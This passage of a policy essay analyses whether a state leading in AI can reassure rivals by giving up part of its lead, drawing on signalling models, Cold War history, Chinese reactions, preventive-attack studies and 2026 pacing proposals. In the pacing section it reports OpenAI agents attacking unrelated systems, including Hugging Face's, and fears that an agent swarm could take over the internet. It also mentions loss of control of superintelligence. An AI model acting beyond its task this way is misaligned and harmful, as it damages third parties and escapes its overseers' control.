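Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the partner is benign, and that benign players cooperate in the first round while hostile ones do not. With these payments in both rounds, each type expects to earn more by revealing its intentions than by hiding them. A hostile player expects a total of $0.89 if it acts openly, but only $0.78 if it pretends to be benign and exploits its partner in the second round, because it gives up the chance to do so in the first. A benign player expects $0.89 if it cooperates in the first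 round and $0.78 if it refuses.

This stops working if the first round matters too little. If the first-round payments are cut to a fifth, a hostile player expects $0.60 from pretending to be benign and $0.44 from acting openly, so it pretends. If the first round matters too much, even benign players will not risk cooperating. Kydd proves that a suitable middle range always exists, however little the players trust each other at first. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that real situations ever fall within that range.

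The two theories differ because a hostile player in Kydd's game loses something by behaving well early on, while an aggressive leader in Patell and Guest's game has nothing to exploit until it wins, when it gains an enormous prize. In Kydd's terms, the early stakes in Patell and Guest's game are tiny compared with the later ones, so an aggressive leader benefits from pretending to have good intentions.

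However, lost lead is not purely a sunk cost, because it hurts an aggressive leader more by making domination less likely. Neither theory covers this mixed case directly, but the earlier numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a sacrifice costs any leader 1, removes the danger of attack and cuts the chance of a decisive advantage from 60% to 20%. An aggressive leader that makes the sacrifice can expect 11, from a 20% chance of gaining 60, minus the cost of 1. If refusing meant certain war, it would lose 10, so it would make the sacrifice despite its aggressive aims, and the sacrifice would not prove good intentions.

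Now suppose the leader thinks the rival would attack only one time in five if the leader refused. An aggressive leader expects 26.8 from refusing, so it refuses. A restrained leader makes the sacrifice, because it would lose 2 on average by refusing and only 1 by making the sacrifice. Giving up lead can therefore prove good intentions when the leader thinks war is unlikely even if it refuses, but not when it expects refusing to lead to war.

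Yoder and Haynes's experiment supports Kydd's mechanism but not all of his optimism. They tested 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and varied the first-round stakes and the chance that a partner was benign. Fewer than 60% of cooperative moves came from benign players when the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, compared with nearly 85% when they were double. As Kydd's theory predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been middling.

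But they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When players started with only one chance in three of meeting a benign partner, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. In Kydd's theory, low trust requires only a smaller first step, but in the laboratory it did lasting damage, which is a bad sign for two governments that already distrust each other. In a newer model, from *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), doubt can also remain after costly reassurance, because over a middle range of costs hostile senders copy the signal so often that the other side is barely willing to believe it.

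### What persuaded Americans about Gorbachev

Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 and wanted to end its confrontation with the United States. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) recounts Kydd's finding that Gorbachev's 1985 proposals to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments, which required little sacrifice from the Soviet Union, had little effect on American opinion. Both liberal and conservative opinion shifted after he accepted American terms on intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut Soviet forces and let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall.

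Of these, the troop cuts come closest to a unilateral sacrifice of lead. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 without waiting for the West to do the same, with major reductions in eastern Europe and along the Chinese border (*Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, 1988). President Reagan approved at once. When a reporter called the cuts a proposal, Reagan corrected him, saying that Gorbachev had already decided on them (Reagan Library, *Informal Exchange With Reporters on Soviet Military Reductions in Europe*, 1988).

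Others in Washington looked at the forces the Soviet Union would still have. *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* (1988), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the cuts encouraging but vague, and noted that the Soviet bloc would keep large advantages in tanks, planes and artillery. Some American military officials feared a trick that might lull NATO into spending less on defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988). The National Security Archive's *The Governors Island Summit, December 1988* records that George H. W. Bush, who was about to succeed Reagan, was choosing advisers who trusted Gorbachev less than Reagan's did. The introduction to a National Intelligence Council memorandum on the withdrawals adds that some of these advisers suspected a scheme to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany.

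The episode fits Kydd's theory, but it does not show that Americans were responding only to proof of good intentions. Withdrawing troops and destroying missiles also made the Soviet Union less able to attack, and the sceptics judged the cuts by that measure. The Soviet Union was also not about to gain a decisive advantage, so an aggressive leader in Gorbachev's place would have had much less reason to fake good intentions with such cuts than the leader of a country that expects to win at AI.

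Changed beliefs also brought Gorbachev only part of the response he needed. Walsh points out that the United States readily agreed to reshape NATO to reassure the Soviet Union but offered little economic help. Democrats in Congress wanted to give more, but President Bush blocked them.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Two years before the troop cuts, Gorbachev himself had to decide whether to believe Reagan's promise to share any defences developed under the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down nuclear missiles. Gorbachev had suggested that the United States might strike first and then use these defences to stop the Soviet Union from retaliating, which would have been a decisive advantage if they had worked.

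The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Reagan and Gorbachev's meeting in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986 shows Reagan trying several kinds of reassurance. He said that the United States had neither the ability nor the wish to do what Gorbachev feared. He offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also recalled that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had offered to place them under international control and had not dictated to the world. Gorbachev then moved on to his next question.

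When Reagan returned to his offer to share at the end of the meeting, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously. He argued that the United States would not let the Soviet Union have oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that handing over its most advanced technology would take a "second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

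Gorbachev asked for a limit on ability. Both countries would commit to stay in the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences for at least ten years and confine their work to laboratories during that time. Such a limit would have protected the Soviet Union whether or not Reagan was sincere, and whoever succeeded him. Gorbachev also claimed that the American programme did not worry him militarily, because the Soviet Union had a different answer to it. If that was true, he rejected Reagan's promise to share the technology even though he had less to fear than a rival facing a decisive advantage would.

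### How Chinese commentators read the slowdown proposals

American plans for AI are open to the objection about milk factories, because the people who promise to share later often want to withhold chips now. In an essay of 12 September 2026 that aimed to preserve the American lead, Amodei called for slower AI development, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's output). The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold China back and shut it out of AI governance.

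China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's warning about Chinese AI as "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An expert cited in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) considered his proposals hostile and groundless.

In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, several Chinese experts saw little difference between the American companies that wanted to slow down and the American officials who refused to. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought both treated AI as the key to continued American hegemony. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume that others will treat them as they would treat others, and that any country that gets ahead will push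 them down.

Most of these public statements from official and state-run outlets came shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, when China had reasons to sound tough, and Chinese officials may think differently in private. The statements also concern a proposal that would have kept the gap between the countries, so they are poor evidence of how China would respond to a real cut in the American lead. But China's suspicion is reasonable by Patell and Guest's logic, since an aggressive leading state would gladly support a slowdown that kept it ahead. Trump did nothing to ease that suspicion when he rejected the calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

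Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. Anthropic did delay a training run in November, but the effect Lifland estimated was too small to change a rival's view of whether the United States will win.

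## How likely a preventive attack is and what acquiescence is worth

How much lead is worth giving up depends on how likely an attack would otherwise be, and on what else the leader gains from the rival's acquiescence. No state is publicly known to have attacked another to stop it from building powerful AI, so estimates have to come from theory and from similar cases, such as attacks on nuclear programmes.

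### Four beliefs behind a decision to attack

Much of the work on this question comes from RAND, an American policy research organization. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to preventive war to be low in absolute terms. By AGI they mean AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. RAND's edition of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding. The newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the four variables RAND used.

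The risk of a preventive attack depends partly on how large a shift in power a government expects. The risk is highest if it believes AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if it also expects the change to be fast and the first state to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind may think it still has time to catch up. Sacrificing some of the lead would directly affect this belief.

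The government must also believe that an attack would work and that it could withstand the consequences. These beliefs depend mostly on how well the leader protects its data centres and how it would retaliate. A sacrifice can even make an attack seem more likely to work, since chips moved to a third country may be easier to destroy.

The last variable is how inevitable conflict seems to the rival, whether as open war or as excessive demands from a leader that has grown stronger. If the rival believed a promise to share, conflict would seem less inevitable.

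RAND's most dangerous case combines several of these beliefs. A government might attack if it thought that AGI would leave it at the mercy of enemies committed to its destruction, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war. The leading state may be able to prevent an attack by changing whichever belief is easiest to change, which may not be the one about its lead.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the more likely attacker is the leader, once it has a monopoly and sees others catching up. This complicates the case for a sacrifice, because a leader that slows down for a few months but still intends to win will have a rival close behind when it wins, which is when it is most tempted to attack. The rival would therefore have reason to ask the leader to promise not to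 attack, too. A leader that accepts a lasting limit on its lead avoids this problem because it never has a monopoly to defend.

### Why some expect sabotage or war

The best-known prediction of sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, quotes its main argument that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They might secretly degrade the system's training or physically damage the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and expect it to deter such bids, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

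In their account, the rival fears that the leader might keep control of superintelligence and use it against the rival, or might lose control of it, which would threaten everyone. A promise to share addresses only the fear of domination. Transferring technology to the rival may reduce that fear, but it doesn't make the leader's own systems safer, and it gives more actors dangerous capability. Slowing down can help with both fears if the leader uses the time to make its systems safer.

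Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar prediction from the assumptions behind the case for racing. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Another government that understands this would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack. Katzke and Futerman identify three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and find problems with each.

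- China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress, but China could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. The race would then have to be very close, and the United States would have no spare months for safety.

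A large sacrifice would produce the last of these. A leader that gives up most of its lead may avoid an attack because its rival now hopes to win, but the rival then races harder than before.

Mazarr, who also works at RAND, thinks the threat of sabotage on this scale is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. He also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single step would give one state complete superiority.

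The risk of a preventive attack depends more on what China's rulers expect than on what American analysts think they should expect. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments for and against the sabotage theory, begins with the premise that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking contradict this, and describe experts who see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. On that evidence, China has little immediate fear for the United States to relieve by sacrificing some of its lead. Mazarr accepts that this could change if one clear threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

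### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the rival

The separately written chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) differ on how much to fear a preventive attack. One is by James Fearon, whose model of preventive war is the source of the limit on power shifts derived earlier. He argues that AGI would not end the protection that nuclear weapons give. If he is right, a nuclear-armed rival has much less reason to attack.

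To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan in advance. Sabotaging the rival's command network would probably disable its forces only for a time. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities or release them from undersea vehicles near its ports.

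Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth counts against nuclear weapons. It has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side tended to win. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a state that cares enough about the issue can outbid a much richer one.

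This protection covers vital interests, but Fearon allows that AGI could help a state seize less important territory, or disable American forces at the start of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A power shift could therefore still matter in disputes that don't threaten national survival, though settling those disputes may require less sacrifice than accepting a smaller lead in AI.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence, and they aim to show what follows for people who believe it. They do not argue for the assumption, so they do not refute Fearon. Both positions can be right, and the leader's choice then depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, a sacrifice prevents little, but the leader also gives up less, since the lead would not bring dominance anyway. If deterrence fails, both the danger of attack and the military value of the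 lead are far larger.

The leading state may also be able to reassure its rival without giving up any of its AI lead. Fearon's claim applies to well-protected nuclear forces, and a rival can improve its protection with decoys, better-isolated communications and more mobile launchers. Katzke and Futerman recount that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike. If the United States accepted similar improvements in China's forces and did not try to defeat them, China would see less danger in an American lead. The United States would also give up some hope of limiting the damage in a nuclear war.

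Karl Mueller, in another chapter, points out that governments act on what they believe, so a rival may attack if it thinks the leader will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. He therefore advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell the military promise of AGI. This restraint doesn't require giving up any computing power, but the American government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that exaggerate to attract investment.

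Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans do the expensive early work and then putting the technology to better use. An attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private company. In either case, China would hold back even if the United States gave up none of its lead.

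Some of this reassurance depends on how fast AI develops. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed it would take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies. In the same collection, Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Fearon's argument depends less on dates, but the countermeasures he describes take time to build, and he thinks a shorter timetable could make panicked responses more likely.

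### Bombing, sabotage and cyberattack

An attack could be anything from a missile strike to bribing an engineer, and sacrificing some of the AI lead would not affect every kind equally. Mueller distinguishes attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible.

Open bombing is the most extreme form of attack, and the United States would know who had done it. Crippling the American AI industry by bombing would take a very large operation, which American nuclear and conventional forces already do much to deter. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might gamble on a limited conventional strike, hoping that the United States would fear escalation too. If the United States gave up some of its lead, that gamble could become less attractive. The risk is probably small already, but the war this might prevent could kill millions of people.

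Covert sabotage might include damaging power equipment, corrupting employees or killing researchers. The rival risks little if it expects to stay hidden, so it may try even when success is unlikely. A modest sacrifice by the leader will probably not deter the rival, because sabotage can look worthwhile even if the leader's advantage is only moderately threatening. But sabotage subtle enough to hide usually does limited damage, so the leader should not give up much of its lead to prevent it.

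Cyberattacks can also be cheap and hard to trace. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, concludes that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, and examines how AI could change this. If AI makes such attacks more powerful, slowing the leading state's programme would be a much safer sacrifice than transferring a model, which might help the rival attack the programme it came from.

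A rival that can steal the leader's models has less reason to destroy the programme and more chance of keeping up. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the United States, because poor security lets rivals keep pace and good security may provoke them to attack. A leader with poor security is therefore already giving up lead without getting any credit for it. If it then secures its laboratories, its lead becomes more durable and the rival becomes more afraid, so the leader may have to deliberately give up more of that lead to keep the risk of attack from rising.

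### What happened to nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on countries that were trying, or seemed to be trying, to build nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The computer worm Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and the United States then bombed three of the sites.

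Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, and their attackers had much stronger air forces. Governments have been more cautious with targets that could do them serious harm. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969 the Soviet Union sounded out other governments about a strike on China's nuclear sites but did not carry one out. The Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor complex in 1994 and negotiated instead.

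These are well-known cases, not a complete count, so they can't be used to estimate a probability. They suggest that open attacks happen mainly when the attacker is stronger and the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. In AI, a weaker state would be attacking a nuclear-armed leader and would have many more sites to destroy. Based on these cases, covert sabotage like Stuxnet therefore seems more likely than an open attack like the 1981 raid.

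The comparison could also understate the chance of an attack on AI. A few Iraqi bombs would have gravely endangered Israel, but they would not have let Iraq rule the world. If China came to believe that American AI would bring permanent domination, it would have a stronger motive than any of these attackers had. Its decision would also depend on whether it expected an attack to succeed. Iraq enlarged its secret nuclear effort after losing the reactor, and a leader in AI that still had its researchers and chip suppliers could also rebuild.

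A smaller lead would not protect AI facilities in a war over something other than AI. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, China and the United States might attack each other's AI industries to apply pressure or weaken the other side. Giving up some of the lead would reduce that danger only if it made a war over Taiwan less likely.

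### What the leader gains besides peace

In the earlier signalling example, war reduced the leader's payoff by 10. If the chance of war is 5%, eliminating it is worth 0.5 and halving it is worth 0.25. A war between nuclear powers could be so destructive that even a 1% chance justifies a considerable sacrifice. But given the low probability that Burdette and Demelash found, much of the case for a sacrifice depends on the other benefits of acquiescence.

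The most important of these may be time. Katzke and Futerman imagine the United States on the verge of building superintelligence, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States waits, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares above all about national survival will then go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. If China's acquiescence reduced the 20% to 5%, waiting would become the safer choice, and the risk to the United States would fall from 10% to 5%, even if there had never been any danger of an attack. Any safety work the United States did while waiting would be a further gain.

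A rival that stops racing is also less likely to cause a disaster. Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies are already visibly doing so. An accident with a Chinese system could harm Americans too, so the leader benefits directly when the rival has time to be careful.

Whether a sacrifice can secure this kind of restraint depends on what the rival would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a version with their numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) With these payoffs, the rival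 does better to hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the leader will. If the rival would get 9 instead of 2 from racing alone, that chance would have to be at least one in two.

A visible slowdown by the leader could raise the rival's estimate, but it may not be enough. A RAND model suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development until states have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the global risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. A leader might therefore get more restraint for each month it gives up if it first helped the rival understand those dangers. However, discussing them could also convince the rival that AI is powerful enough to be worth fighting over.

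Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that delay is also dangerous, because during a long approach to AGI states would be unsure of each other's abilities and intentions and could easily miscalculate. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Her argument applies most strongly to a slowdown that the rival cannot observe, which would prolong the uncertainty without reassuring anyone. A slowdown that the rival could verify would reduce some of that uncertainty.

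### Hardening and deterrence as alternatives

A leader can also avoid attack by making it harder to carry out or more damaging to the attacker. Mueller groups the options into three approaches: protect and preempt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward. Sacrificing some of the lead falls under reassure and reward.

Protection includes hiding and hardening data centres, defending them against missiles and hackers, and building spares. Clark reports that RAND's study recommends dispersed and redundant data centres if AGI depends on very large amounts of computing power. Protection works whatever the rival's motives are and requires no trust. However, most of the money must be spent in advance, and duplicated sites and strict security can slow the leader's own progress, which uses up some of its lead. Protection can also leave gaps, and the rival will look for the weakest point. Preemption,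 which means striking the rival's forces before it can use them, risks starting the war that the leader wants to avoid.

Threatening retaliation may look cheaper, because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. Such threats work best against large attacks. A nuclear threat is hard to believe as a response to a small attack, and the threat of a matching attack on the rival's AI may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it has less to lose. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked. Mueller considers better means of tracing attacks clearly desirable, and they don't set back the leader's AI programme.

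The worked example based on Fearon's model allows a rough comparison of the three. In that example, the rival had a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, and the leader had to cancel 0.225 of the planned power shift to prevent an attack. If the leader hardened its data centres enough to cut that chance to 0.4, the rival could expect 5 × (0.4 − 0.2), or 1, from attacking. This matches the earlier case where war cost the rival 0.3 instead of 0.2, so the leader would not have to cancel any of the shift. A threat of retaliation could also raise the rival's cost of war to 0.3. Either way, the leader would hand over all of today's stakes and keep 4 of the total of 5, less whatever it spent on the hardening or the threat, compared with 3.5 if it cancelled part of the shift instead.

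The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out some of the risks of hardening. A rival that sees new defences going up may decide to attack before they are finished. Rulers who fear domination above all else may still attack a well-defended leader, because hardening does not reduce that danger. But the example shows why a leader should weigh hardening against giving up lead before it gives up any, since a modest improvement in protection could replace a large sacrifice.

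The approaches can also conflict. A leader cannot make its chips both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure the rival, and Mueller adds that deliberately exposing an industry as large and as privately owned as the American one would be hard in any case. A leader can more easily combine hardening with slowing down, or with a reward that continues only while the rival behaves well, which Mueller thinks tends to work better than a one-time reward. He warns that reputations change slowly, so even real restraint may at first do little to make the United States look less threatening.

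Several RAND researchers would rely mainly on resilience. Mazarr would combine it with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States kept investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without slowing AI progress. These plans could provide much of the protection from attack that sacrificing some of the lead would, perhaps while giving up less. They would do less to slow the race, so a leader that also wanted more time for safety would still need to persuade its rival to hold back.

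## What the leader loses with each part of its lead

Plans built on resilience appeal to American strategists partly because they leave the US lead intact. The value of keeping that lead depends on what it consists of. The US lead over China looks small when measured by the months between comparable models, but very large when measured in chips. Giving up a third of the lead in months could therefore have very different consequences from giving up a third of the lead in chips.

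### Months, chips and AI workers

An analyst can measure the lead in time by picking a test and counting the months between the first American model to reach a certain score and the first Chinese model to do so. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American companies six to nine months ahead in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution). Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. Such figures depend on the choice of test and leave out any model that a company keeps for its own use.

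Analysts estimate a country's computing power from how many advanced chips it has and how fast they are. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much as China. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research organization Forethought. Such estimates can differ because some chips are smuggled and Chinese companies rent others abroad. At a ratio of nine, China would need a little over three years to reach the present American level if it doubled its computing power every year.

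A third measure is the number of AI workers, meaning how many copies of a model a country can use at once in its offices, laboratories and armed forces. Parrack infers this number from computing power. If the two countries' models are about equally good, a country with nine times the computing power can run about nine times as many workers. This may overstate the American advantage, because American chips and cloud services also help Chinese models spread, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

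All three measures leave out much of what makes a country strong. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why model capabilities should count as decisive while manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances get little attention, and how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. A leader six months ahead on tests may therefore have much less than six months of military advantage to give up. Bauschard still thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

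### Why nine times the chips gives only a few months

This is partly because American computing power is spread over several competing companies. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, compared with a national ratio of nine.

Extra chips also bring diminishing returns. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both companies' models are equally capable. The square root of 3.5 is 1.87, so a reasonable rule of thumb is that research speed grows with the square root of computing power.

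Copying explains the rest. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those China produces with its own chips, talent and data and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. Anyone can also build on the models that American companies release openly. A country that copies well can stay a few months behind with far fewer chips than it would need without copying.

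For tilmanr and Schaeffer, the important question is therefore how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The gap might shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If half of China's monthly progress came from American work, and a six-month American pause cut off that source completely, the gap would narrow by only three months. In practice, the source would not be cut off immediately, because existing American models would still be ahead at first and Chinese companies could keep copying them for a while.

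This reduces what the leader loses by pausing, but it also makes the pause a smaller concession. A leader that paused while cracking down on copying might give up none of its lead.

### When a lost month costs more than a month

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If this continues, a lead of the same number of months can mean a much larger difference in ability.

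Suppose research produces one unit of progress a month, and four units a month once AI can do most of the research itself. A leader that is six months ahead starts with a gap of 6 units. It reaches the faster stage six months before the rival does, and the gap grows by 3 units a month during that time. When the rival reaches the same stage, the gap is 24 units, although the leader is still six months ahead.

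If the leader had given up one month early on and never made it up, the gap would have been 20 units. The leader would have lost 4 units by giving up a month that seemed to be worth 1. But if the leader could make up the month before the faster stage began, neither its loss nor the rival's gain would last. How much the leader loses by giving up time therefore depends largely on whether it can make up that time.

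Copying limits how far the gap can grow. In this example, a rival that could reproduce every new American model within two months would never be more than 8 units behind, however well the leader had protected its original six-month lead. Parrack similarly argues that much or all of the American lead could disappear overnight if China can steal a model or the methods behind it.

### What the pacing proposals would cost

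The late 2026 debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the most advanced AI research, is the closest thing to a real test of what a leader loses by giving up time. The proposals are meant to make AI safe. Any reassurance they gave China would mostly be a side effect, and nobody chose the size of the proposed slowdowns with that in mind.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The statement warned that competition puts intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei cited a recent incident as another reason to slow down, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared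 that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, alongside its six-week training delay.

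Lifland estimated the effect of such measures using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a paper from the same group, considered a stronger measure, a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They estimated how long this would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace.

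| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one main training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
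| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

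The training delay achieves so little presumably because the postponed run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model's figure for the delay is slightly too low. Waiting periods are similarly weak because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

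If China kept its own pace, two or three days would be about 1% of a six-to-nine-month lead. Four weeks would be between a tenth and a sixth of it, and a year would exceed the whole lead. The real loss from Anthropic's training delay is probably even smaller, because other American companies kept working and the American lead depends on whichever company is ahead.

These estimates are less certain than they look in the table. They all come from one group or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also calls the figures for the longer waiting period highly uncertain. But the difference between six weeks and two or three days is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate. A leader that wants credit for slowing down has to slow its research, and postponing a training run barely does that.

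Making AI safe may take far more time than any of these measures would provide. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. On that view, even if the leader used its whole lead to slow down, it would not have enough time to make the risks that small.

### Forethought's case that the United States can afford to slow down

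Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing holds and asks whether the United States could pace without unacceptable harm to its national security. Pacing here means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping its share of computing power, while continuing to use AI.

Parrack first considers whether slowing down might not delay progress overall. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organizations that its agents had misbehaved. A company working at a steadier pace might progress as quickly as one that rushed if it avoided such setbacks. This is plausible, but OpenAI is one company, and another could slow down and still have accidents.

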